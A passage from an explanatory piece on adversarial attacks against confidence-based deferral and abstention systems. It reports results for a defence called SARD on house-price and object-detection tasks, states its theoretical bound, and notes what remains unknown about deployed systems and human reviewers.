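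SARD prevented most of the damage, but its accuracy under the untargeted attack was 49.8%, well below the 61.0% that the main model would have achieved by answering everything. Without an attack, SARD was only six percentage points more accurate than the main model. An operator who expected frequent untargeted attacks might therefore do better never to defer.

Two other tests gave more favourable results. The first task was to predict Californian house prices, with experts trained on different regions. The second was to locate and classify objects in photographs, with one expert for animals and one for vehicles. Better performance means a lower house-price error and a higher detection score.

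| Test | Main model alone | Ordinary router: no attack → worst attack | SARD: no attack → worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, error | 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Object detection, score | 39.5 | 44.4 → 9.7 | 43.9 → 39.0 |

On house prices, SARD kept nearly all the benefit of consulting experts. On object detection, the untargeted attack removed that benefit but left the system only slightly worse than the main model alone.

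The theory behind SARD is a consistency guarantee. Suppose that the main model's error is within ε₀ of the lowest possible and that the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its lowest possible value. For an unrestricted family of routers and the logistic version of the loss, the system's loss under attack then satisfies

excess loss under attack ≤ ε₀ + ln 2 · ε₁

Given this inequality, minimising the training loss is a sensible way to minimise the loss under attack. However, the inequality does not certify the decision on any particular input, and the lowest possible loss may itself be high. It also applies to a training loss that is difficult to minimise. SARD instead uses a smoother and larger substitute, for which the corresponding bound may stay above zero even after perfect training.

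The experiments assume that the perturbation affects only the router, and that the main model and the experts answer as they would have on the original input. This is reasonable for a person who cannot see the change, but the main model is also a neural network, and an attacker who can alter its input could try to fool it too. Attacking the router and the main model together could do more damage than the tables show.

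### Systems in use

These four studies used fixed sets of questions and images, and the experts in the deferral tests were simulated or were other trained models. None of the studies observed a deployed system, so they don't establish how often attackers try to manipulate confidence scores, what access those attackers have, or whether operators notice.

As with ACE, the damage depends on how many inputs an attacker can alter. In the sorting office, the machine normally accepts 900 letters and gets 9 wrong, a selective risk of 1%. If an attacker makes it misread 10 of the other 891 with high confidence, the risk rises to 2.1%, and if the attacker does this to 450, it rises to 51%. The error rates in the experiments usually cover only the attacked inputs, not all the inputs an operator handles.

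It is also unknown how the people who review rejected inputs would respond to an attack. The simulated experts were equally accurate no matter how many cases they received. In the mass abstention attack on the sorting office, the clerk's pile grows from 100 letters to 990, and a tired or hurried clerk might misread more of them or fall days behind.
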